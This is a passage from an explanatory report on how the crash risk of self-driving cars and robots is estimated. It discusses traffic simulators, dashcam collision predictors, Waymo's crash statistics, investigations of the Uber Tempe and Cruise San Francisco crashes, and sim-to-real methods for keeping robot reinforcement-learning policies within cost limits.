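The comparisons on measures that the simulator was not tuned to match are more informative. The severity of simulated crashes, estimated from the change in speed on impact, resembled that of recorded crashes, and the distances and post-encroachment times in near misses also resembled the recorded data. But these results come from the same roundabout as the training data, and severity depends partly on crash type, which was tuned. A real forecast would apply the tuned simulator to another roundabout, or to later years, and then count crashes. The paper includes a second real roundabout,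 in Germany, but uses it only to check normal driving.

In the Leeds study, Liu, Prato and Markkula counted crashes directly in their learned simulator, without tuning it, and the annual totals were either zero or far too high, with 47,304 at junction d. Five simulated hours are too few for a fair test, since a single crash in that time scales up to 1,752 a year. But the simulator produced 27 crashes in those five hours at junction d, where the police recorded eight in three years. Its near misses were fairly realistic, presumably because its training data contained many near misses and hardly any crashes.

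The Michigan group has since moved from one roundabout to a small road network. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic on Mcity, the university's test track, and obtained 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement again comes from fitting. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and that an optimizer adjusts the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crash types matches the record. The recorded rate is also a statewide average, while the simulation replicates a closed track that has no ordinary traffic.

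The simulator estimates crash rates for driving software. Because crashes are rare, the researchers make dangerous manoeuvres by other cars much more common and then correct for the increase. If a manoeuvre is a thousand times as frequent in the test as in normal traffic, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. For Autoware, an open-source driving program, they estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier estimated one every 240 miles, even though the program received perfect information about its surroundings.

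The correction removes the effect of the artificial danger, but not errors in how the simulated drivers behave. Autoware's high crash rate is plausible, because Autoware failed 8 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. The simulation also revealed a fault at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. The crash rate has not been checked against physical driving. At one crash per 330 miles, this would take only a modest amount of driving, but Liu, Wang and colleagues designed their track tests only to show that the method is feasible on real vehicles.

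### Collision predictors trained on dashcam clips

Dashcam predictors use the last few seconds of video to estimate whether the filming car is about to crash. Their developers need examples of crashes, so they work with edited collections in which crashes are far more common than on the road. For *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), who work for the dashcam company Nexar, reviewed the test clips of three older collections and found that many of the crashes did not involve the filming car.

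| Collection | Crashes of the filming car | Other crashes | Clips of ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 (40%) | 0 |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 (44%) | 0 |
| DAD | 13 | 150 (92%) | 301 |
| Nexar | 672 | 0 | 672 |

A network trained with such labels learns to raise an alarm at any visible crash, including one two lanes away that poses no threat. DADA-2000 and DoTA also contain no ordinary driving, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them. Goldshmidt and colleagues removed the irrelevant crashes and, for these two collections, took a few dozen "ordinary" clips from the opening seconds of crash videos.

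On the corrected test sets, two published predictors, DSTA and UString, did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61. Nexar's own model, BADAS1.0, which was trained on 40,000 of the company's videos, scored 0.91 on Nexar's clips but 0.72 on DoTA. A smaller version, trained on the 1,500 public clips of the *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025), dropped from 0.88 to 0.70. Both scored higher on the other two collections than on DoTA, with 0.87 and 0.77 on DADA-2000, and 0.99 and 0.87 on DAD, which has only 13 relevant crashes. The makeshift ordinary clips in DoTA may explain part of the drop there.

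Another common score, average precision, can be high even when a model ranks clips poorly. It averages the share of alarms that are correct over all possible thresholds, so random guesses score about the same as the share of crashes in the test set. UString's average precision on DoTA is as high as 0.90 only because 89% of the corrected DoTA clips are crashes. On DAD its average precision is 0.06, yet its AUROC is slightly better there (0.61 against 0.54).

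None of the four test sets has a realistic share of dangerous clips, so the paper does not measure how many alarms would be right on the road. In one of its experiments, a BADAS model caught 93.9% of the dangerous clips, and 78.5% of its alarms were right. If half the clips were dangerous, as in Nexar's main test set, the model raised a false alarm on about 26% of the ordinary ones. At the same detection and false alarm rates, if one clip in a thousand were dangerous, roughly 1 alarm in 270 would be right.

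Nexar's dangerous clips also include near-collisions in which an emergency manoeuvre prevented the crash. These are useful for training, but a model that learns from them estimates the chance of a crash or a near-collision, while crash records count only crashes.

Early warnings can be misleading too. Ten annotators trained in defensive driving marked when they would have reacted, typically 1.7 seconds before impact. On Nexar's clips, DSTA and UString warned nine to ten seconds ahead on average, compared with 3.9 seconds for BADAS1.0. Scoring that rewards early warnings would favour DSTA and UString, but a warning that early probably has nothing to do with the crash that follows.

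The smaller BADAS model caught a lower share of incidents with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than with cars, and did worst with animals. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such cases in its training data. Their comparison with existing warning systems is weak, because the "industrial" baseline is an open-source program that uses one camera and fixed distance limits, while commercial systems typically combine cameras with radar.

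### Miles needed and miles driven

The most direct check on any predicted crash rate is to drive and count, and the distance required depends on the question. The 275 million miles without a death mentioned earlier would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is better, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per mile (1.09 per 100 million miles) and λ the fleet's. The constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion. For a fleet with half the human rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion, but only roughly, because its approximation is poor when it expects just six deaths. Detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles.

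Waymo's driverless fleet has now passed that last figure. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the fleet's crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
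| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. The 180 crashes are enough to estimate the fleet's injury-crash rate to within about 15%. Only about three crashes caused serious injury or death, against an expected 58, and that gap is still far too large to be chance. Results for single cities can be much weaker. Atlanta had no serious crashes, a 100% reduction, but over only 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the local human benchmark of 0.22.

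The record does not settle the question of deaths. Waymo's total is close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody died. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The two measures also differ in that RAND's benchmark counts deaths on all American roads, while Waymo's comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes and leaves out freeways.

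Waymo makes this comparison itself, using crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and publishes the data so that others can repeat it. It gives more weight in the benchmark to the districts where it drives most, and raises the injury benchmark to account for the 32% of human injury crashes that never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The totals combine many versions of the software, and none of the cities has much snow.

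*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives an outside count over a shorter period. The institute's researchers judged that 64 reported crashes in about 50 million driverless miles were serious enough that police would normally record them, a rate of 1.3 per million miles.

It is harder to tell whether Waymo predicted its own crash record. Waymo (2023) cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance as earlier evidence of safety. In the reconstructions, Waymo's software drove in simulated versions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later reduction in injury crashes was also 82%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the reconstructions did not measure how often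 the software meets such situations or how often it causes crashes that a human driver would not.

Outsiders could check a forecast only if Waymo published it before the driving took place and it gave a crash rate per mile, with a margin of error, for a stated kind of crash and area. Waymo's safety page gives no such number. It describes the crash record as an after-the-fact check on an internal approval process, and Waymo's September 2026 announcement of the latest figures refers readers to a paper on the criteria for that approval. Outsiders can use the published data to compare the fleet with human drivers, but they cannot use the safety page to test how accurately Waymo estimated the danger beforehand.

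## Two self-driving crashes and what the software judged

Recordings from a single crash can show what the software estimated beforehand, which crash counts cannot. They include how it classified each object, what path it predicted and when it began to brake. Investigators have published these details for two crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Before the impact, the software in both cars judged danger mainly by whether the predicted path of a person or vehicle crossed the car's own.

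### Tempe, March 2018

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., the car was travelling at 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The main source on the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes how the software predicted paths:

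1. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. The class determined the object's likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.
3. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
4. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

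The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
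| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

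The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as about two seconds before impact. The software first predicted a collision 0.8 seconds after that point, and then a built-in delay began. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

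Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. Because of the delay, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The one-second delay mattered less than it may seem. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have been going about 35 mph at the point of impact. Because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, the car had too little time to slow down further. With the higher limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, its speed would have been about 23 mph. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes.

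### Which parts failed in Tempe

The object classifier was presumably a learned model, since the NTSB says developing such systems relies on machine learning. Its changing output started the chain of errors. But based on the NTSB's description, discarding past positions, treating unknown objects as stationary and delaying the brakes were design choices. A more robust design could have kept tracking the object even as its classification changed.

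The design assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that an attentive operator would handle any exceptions. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered real jaywalkers during tests. The company therefore knew about this distribution shift but had not built that knowledge into the path predictions.

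The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

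Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its test sites. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. But this record covered the software and its operators together. An attentive operator could brake for a jaywalker before a bad prediction caused a crash, so the record could not show how the software would perform without one.

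The software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The fault was discovered when investigators asked Uber to play back the car's sensor data. Uber stopped road testing, and Arizona suspended its permission to test. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, its software kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allowed for jaywalking. It also braked without the delay, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two operators.

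Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because the engineers already knew which crash it had to avoid. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

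The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require applications and have experts review them. When the NTSB published its report, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still had no such approval process.

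### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise taxi, which had no one inside, was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan when the Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her too, stopped with her underneath, and then tried to pull over.

Cruise (2024) published two outside investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes in a heavily redacted report. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table gives the main events, with times relative to the taxi's impact.

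| Seconds | What happened | What the software estimated or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal | It soon predicted that she would cross the taxi's lane, and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | She was in the Nissan's lane, about to stop | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | It predicted that neither would enter the taxi's path |
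| −2.0 | The Nissan was carrying her along | Its tracking of her became intermittent |
| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane | It did not yet brake |
| −0.41 | She lay ahead of the taxi | It predicted an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | The taxi was travelling at 19.1 mph | It ordered braking and steering because something occupied the space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph | It classified the impact as a side collision |
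| 1.78 | The taxi stopped with her underneath | It did not accept the position as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The taxi started to pull over | It was following its response to a side collision |
| 5.8 | The taxi was dragging her | It detected a mismatch in wheel rotation and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, about 20 feet farther on | It was no longer tracking her |

A deep-learning model predicted the paths of other road users. Exponent found that the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until the first collision, and that their predicted paths were compatible with that collision. But when planning the taxi's route, the software checked only for conflicts with the taxi's path. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit the woman, or where she might land if it did. Exponent's description of the planning software is largely blacked out in the public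 version of the report, so it is unclear how much of that software was learned.

Exponent and Koopman differ on how avoidable the second collision was. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman completely by sending the brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to hazards they expect. Koopman argues that the danger signs began earlier, when traffic blocked her in the next lane and another car then hit her in view of the taxi's cameras.

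Exponent's figure supports Koopman. The taxi had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment it could brake in time, so software that responded to the first collision within that time should have stopped the taxi before it hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the second collision might have been unavoidable even with such a response.

Koopman also criticizes the taxi's behaviour when she first crossed its lane. It sped up by 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was there, because the learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction also captured little of the wider danger of a person being caught between lanes of moving traffic.

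### Why the taxi moved again

After an impact, a separate estimate of severity determined what the taxi did next. The collision detector compared sensor data with a threshold that varied with conditions, then estimated how severe the impact was from factors such as the type of object and which side of the car it had hit. If the taxi hit a person head-on, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The response to a side collision was less severe, and the taxi would pull over out of traffic.

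The detector used the latest tracking data to find where the impact had occurred. The woman was so low and close to the taxi that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the detector wrongly placed her beside the taxi. Exponent found that the earlier failures to classify her as a pedestrian did not affect the taxi's response, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person.

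A map error also contributed. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The taxi started moving again after about a twentieth of a second, before remote staff in Arizona could connect to it.

The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. A monitor for mechanical faults registered this as a vehicle fault and stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software still had not recognized that someone was underneath, although the side camera had her legs in view throughout.

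Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction. The taxi failed because of poor tracking, a wrong map and a fixed response that was dangerous if the estimated point of impact was wrong. Koopman argues that once the taxi lost track of a person another car had just hit, it should have waited for permission from remote staff before moving.

### How Cruise estimated the risk afterwards

This was the first time a Cruise vehicle had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. By the rule of three, five million miles without such an injury would still have been consistent with a true rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that another collision in which this fault could cause serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based this estimate on a three-week review of past driving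 data and simulations of similar situations.

The lower end of the range fits the record better. If such a collision happens once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in the first five million is about 39%. If it happens once every 100 million miles, the chance is about 5%. One collision is not enough to establish the rate, and the recall report does not explain how Cruise calculated the range.

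Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* describes an earlier crash in which a Cruise car braked too late and hit the back of a bus at about 10 mph. The bus had behaved normally, but the software wrongly predicted the movement of articulated vehicles, which have two connected sections. Correcting that error did not fix the collision detector, which had a different fault.

Cruise took several hours to find out what had happened in San Francisco, even though it had the data. The full video was available in Cruise's systems from 2:14 a.m., but staff received no notice of it until 6:28. An engineer worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45. Engineers later asked whether Cruise should take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Cruise's leaders refused, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

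Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators that day, but connection problems interrupted some of the meetings, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide. It then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the taxi still in the same crash. The recall covered the response after an impact, so it did not address the failure to anticipate the first collision.

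### Finding errors from outside the car

Crash investigators start from a crash, so they can explain why an estimate was wrong but cannot tell how often similar estimates are wrong. To find out, they would also need to search the records of uneventful trips, for example for objects the software kept reclassifying or people it stopped tracking near a moving car. Companies hold those records, and outsiders usually see only what the car does.

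Outside observers can still find a pattern before it causes a serious injury. When NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, it used two crash reports that Cruise had to file and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations filmed by cameras on its buses.

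Footage from a bus can prove that a car passed illegally without showing what the car's software estimated. The software might have failed to recognize the bus or its stop signal, predicted that no child would step out, or applied the wrong traffic rule. Each fault would need a different repair, and all but the last would involve a wrong estimate of the situation.

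## Cost limits met in simulation and broken on real robots

Engineers at Uber and Cruise specified by hand how their cars should respond to danger. Many robots instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and a danger estimate can be part of that training. The training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. Because robots break things when they learn by trial and error, they usually train in a simulator, so the limit applies to the simulated cost.

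### Reward under a cost limit

The formal version of this task is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the robot takes an action, receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, and moves to a new state. The policy π should solve:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs and d is the budget. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100, and a budget of 10 allows a cost of 1 on roughly a tenth of the steps.

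Training programs use a cost critic's predictions to enforce the budget. Some update the policy to raise the reward while the predicted cost is under budget, and to lower the cost when it is over. Others subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight that grows while the policy is over budget. In both cases, if the critic's predictions are too low for the physical robot, training stops reducing the cost too early.

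The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so a robot with a cost of 0 in nine runs and 90 in the tenth averages 9 and meets a limit of 10. The limit also applies only during training, unlike a safety filter, which overrides a policy's actions while the robot is running.

### Why an average over simulators can be too low

With domain randomization, the training program draws many sets of simulator parameters ξ, such as mass, friction and motor strength, from a range that engineers choose. It then requires the average cost across these simulators to stay under budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the real cost can still be higher.

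One reason policies break cost limits on real robots is that the limit applies to the average cost across simulators. A policy with a cost of 4 in half of the simulators and 16 in the other half meets a limit of 10. If the real robot resembles the simulators in the second half, the cost will be about 16.

The other is an error that all the simulators share. An example from As and colleagues has three states. The robot starts in a neutral state and moves once, either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step from then on, or to one that gives neither. It can choose between a bold and a cautious action. The table uses a discount of 0.99, an error of 5 percentage points and a budget of 54.45.

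| Action | Chance of the costly state, every simulator | Simulated cost | Chance of the costly state, reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55% | 54.45 | 60% | 59.40 |
| Cautious | 50% | 49.50 | 55% | 54.45 |

Training selects the bold action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. In reality, only the cautious action is within budget. Sampling more simulators would not help, because they all share the same error.

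Widening the range of parameters is the usual response, and As and colleagues tested it on a simulated race car. They trained policies with a throttle parameter drawn from 0.4 to 0.6, then from wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9, and tested them in a more realistic simulator. Even the policies trained on the widest range broke the cost limit, because the training simulators ignored the forces between tyres and ground, and varying the throttle parameter can't make up for that.

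### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove an upper bound on the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL ÷ (1 − γ)] × D

- D is the mismatch in dynamics for a given state and action. It is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the average distance one would have to move the simulator's predictions to turn them into the real outcomes.
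- L is a Lipschitz constant. It limits how much the total future cost, under the real dynamics, can change when the state changes by one unit.
- γ ÷ (1 − γ) accounts for errors at every later step. At γ = 0.99 it is 99.
- The second average runs over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in them, so a mismatch in places the policy avoids adds nothing.

Suppose the discount is 0.99, L is 1 and the average mismatch is 0.01. The second term is then 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. A policy with a simulated cost of 9.5 appears to meet a budget of 10, but its real cost could be as high as 10.49. The policy is only sure to meet the budget if its simulated cost is 9.01 or less.

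The bound is a worst case, so the real cost may well be lower than 10.49. The bound also depends heavily on L, which is large for a robot walking along a ledge because moving a few centimetres can take it from no cost to a large one. With L at 10, the same mismatch adds 9.9, and almost no useful policy could pass. A longer planning horizon has a similar effect. At a discount of 0.999, the mismatch in the original example adds 9.99 instead of 0.99.

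The bound suggests adding its second term to the cost during training. As and colleagues prove that if the added penalty is at least as large as the true worst-case mismatch term, any policy within budget in simulation is also within budget in reality. But measuring L and D requires data from the physical robot, which training in simulation is meant to avoid.

### Disagreement between simulators as a substitute

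SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") replaces the unknown mismatch with something a computer can measure in simulation:

1. The program runs the policy in one of the randomized simulators.
2. At each step, it gives the same state and action to n other simulators with different parameters.
3. It calculates the variance of each component of their predicted next states and adds these up to get v(s, a).
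4. It records the cost as c + λv instead of c, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. It trains the policy on these costs in the usual way.

With λ = 45, for example, a step with v = 0.02 receives a cost of 0.9 even if nothing goes wrong. The policy learns to avoid situations where small differences in physics change the outcome. For a simulated cart balancing a pole, disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the cart was pushing hard. Eight simulators per step were enough to keep three test tasks within their cost limits, and using up to 32 made training only slightly slower.

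Disagreement is a good substitute only if the real robot behaves roughly like one of the simulators. The supporting proof assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones and that the predictions always have some minimum spread. If the simulators all leave out the same motor delay and have no random noise, they predict the same wrong next state and v is zero.

In the three-state example with noise, the simulators are identical, so v measures only the randomness of the move itself, which is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one. The safer action therefore gets a slightly higher penalty. A large enough λ would still rule out the bold action by using up the budget, but the simulators give no way to tell how large λ has to be.

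In the more realistic race-car simulator, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the cost limit, even though its training simulators all shared the error of leaving out tyre forces. This is probably because simulators with different throttle settings disagree most when the car is driven hard, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Disagreement caused by the throttle settings can therefore be high in the same situations where the missing tyre forces make the simulators inaccurate.

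As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual gap in cost between the training and test simulators. The average penalty was at least as large as the gap in all six simulated tasks, though only barely in one with a walking humanoid. Plain domain randomization exceeded the cost limit in all six. In most of these tasks, the test simulators varied a property that training had held fixed, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. A team can run this kind of check before using a real robot, and its warning was correct for the race car.

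### Trials on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They trained each method from five random starting points.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive to a goal past three obstacles | Walk and turn at commanded speeds |
| Cost | The car's kinetic energy while it is hitting an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the arena | 1 for each step with any joint beyond 75% of its maximum angle in either direction |
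| Trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Plain domain randomization | Within the limit in simulation, over it on the car | Within the limit in simulation, over it on the robot |
| SPiDR | Within the limit on the car | Within the limit on the robot |

The paper charts the hardware costs without listing the values, and calls the violations under plain domain randomization dramatic. The result on the Go1 was the same with a different training algorithm. The penalty did not make the robots noticeably worse at their tasks, and it helped on the car, because policies trained with plain domain randomization drove faster and often overshot the goal.

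A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. On the race car, As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and zero. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of zero, training did not find a policy that met its target even in simulation. A smaller budget also applies the same margin everywhere, while using disagreement adds caution mostly where the physics is uncertain.

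RAMU, an earlier method for robust training, followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. This comparison is less informative because RAMU trained in a single simulator without domain randomization, which As and colleagues suggest is the main reason it failed.

The trials are stronger evidence that plain domain randomization fails than that SPiDR is safe. One clear violation on hardware is enough to refute a simulated estimate, but five or ten runs per policy provide little evidence about rare accidents. If five policies each walked ten times without falling, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. The cost on the Go1 is also precautionary, since a joint at 75% of its range has not yet hit anything. One reason As and colleagues chose it is that the robot's joint sensors measure angles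 reliably. A limit on contact force would be harder to check.

The choice of λ weakens the claim that the method needs no real data. To choose it, As and colleagues recommend estimating v in simulation and picking λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost. Engineers then start with the highest plausible value on the physical robot and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is high enough, even the first run is safe, and later runs only improve performance. But knowing what is high enough requires knowing how good the simulator is. The final λ is also tuned on the same robot used for the test, so the cost measured there partly reflects that tuning, much like the crash rates of the traffic simulators described earlier.

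### Testing a new policy on an old policy's records

In these trials, the researchers learned that a simulated cost was too low when the policy ran and exceeded the limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method, Dejavu, that is meant to detect this beforehand. The method applies when a safe older policy is already running in the real environment. Engineers train a candidate replacement in simulation, then use the older policy's records to estimate the cost the candidate would incur in the real environment.

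Kim and colleagues sort evidence for robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. SPiDR has a formal guarantee, whose assumptions cannot be checked in simulation, and empirical results from two robots. Dejavu has a statistical guarantee that relies on data from the place where the policy will operate.

Suppose a delivery robot's old policy slows down in 80% of its approaches to a wet patch and keeps its speed in the other 20%. A candidate policy would keep its speed in 40%. Keeping speed has a cost of 1, and slowing down has a cost of 0. In 1,000 recorded approaches, the old policy kept its speed 200 times, for an average cost of 0.2. To estimate the candidate's cost from these records, each of those 200 gets an importance weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. The weighted costs average 0.4 over the 1,000 approaches, which is the candidate's true average cost.

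For longer runs, the weight at each step is the product of these ratios so far:

weight at step t = product over steps 0 to t of [candidate's probability of the action ÷ old policy's probability of the action]

The calculation needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions, which engineers can compute exactly. The records already reflect the physics, so errors in the simulator do not bias the estimate. The old policy must have some randomness, though, because an action it never takes leaves no record of its consequences.

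Multiplying the ratios over many steps can give a very large product. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies to about 21,000, and one such run would outweigh all the others. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the product, at about 2.7 in their experiments, and train the candidate policy to stay close to the old one.

**A running upper bound.** The average weighted cost is still only an estimate, so Dejavu calculates an upper bound on it, in the form of a series of bets. The program first divides each run's weighted cost by its largest possible value, which gives a number Y between 0 and 1. To test whether the true average could be as high as m, it starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and updates it after every run:

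new capital = old capital × [1 + b(m − Y)]

The stake b depends only on earlier runs. If the true average is m, the bet is fair and the capital has no tendency to grow. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the capital reaches 1/α, the program rejects m as too high. The upper bound is the highest value the program has not yet rejected.

For example, if m = 0.5, b = 1, α = 5% and every run has Y = 0.2, each run multiplies the capital by 1.3. The capital passes 20 after 12 runs, and the program can then rule out an average of 0.5.

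This bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds after every run simultaneously, so engineers can check it as often as they like and stop when the result is good enough. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checking raises the chance of stopping on a lucky streak.

**The promotion rule.** The candidate replaces the old policy as soon as

upper bound + allowance for costs after the recording ends ≤ cost limit

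If this has not happened after a set number of runs, the engineers reject the candidate and keep the old policy. They can reuse the records to test the next candidate.

A system that keeps learning may go through many such tests, and a 5% risk in each would soon add up. Dejavu sets a total risk for the system's whole lifetime and divides it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the next test. In the experiments, the total is 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. So the chance that any policy ever deployed exceeds the limit should be at most 10%.

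### Assumptions and data cost

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

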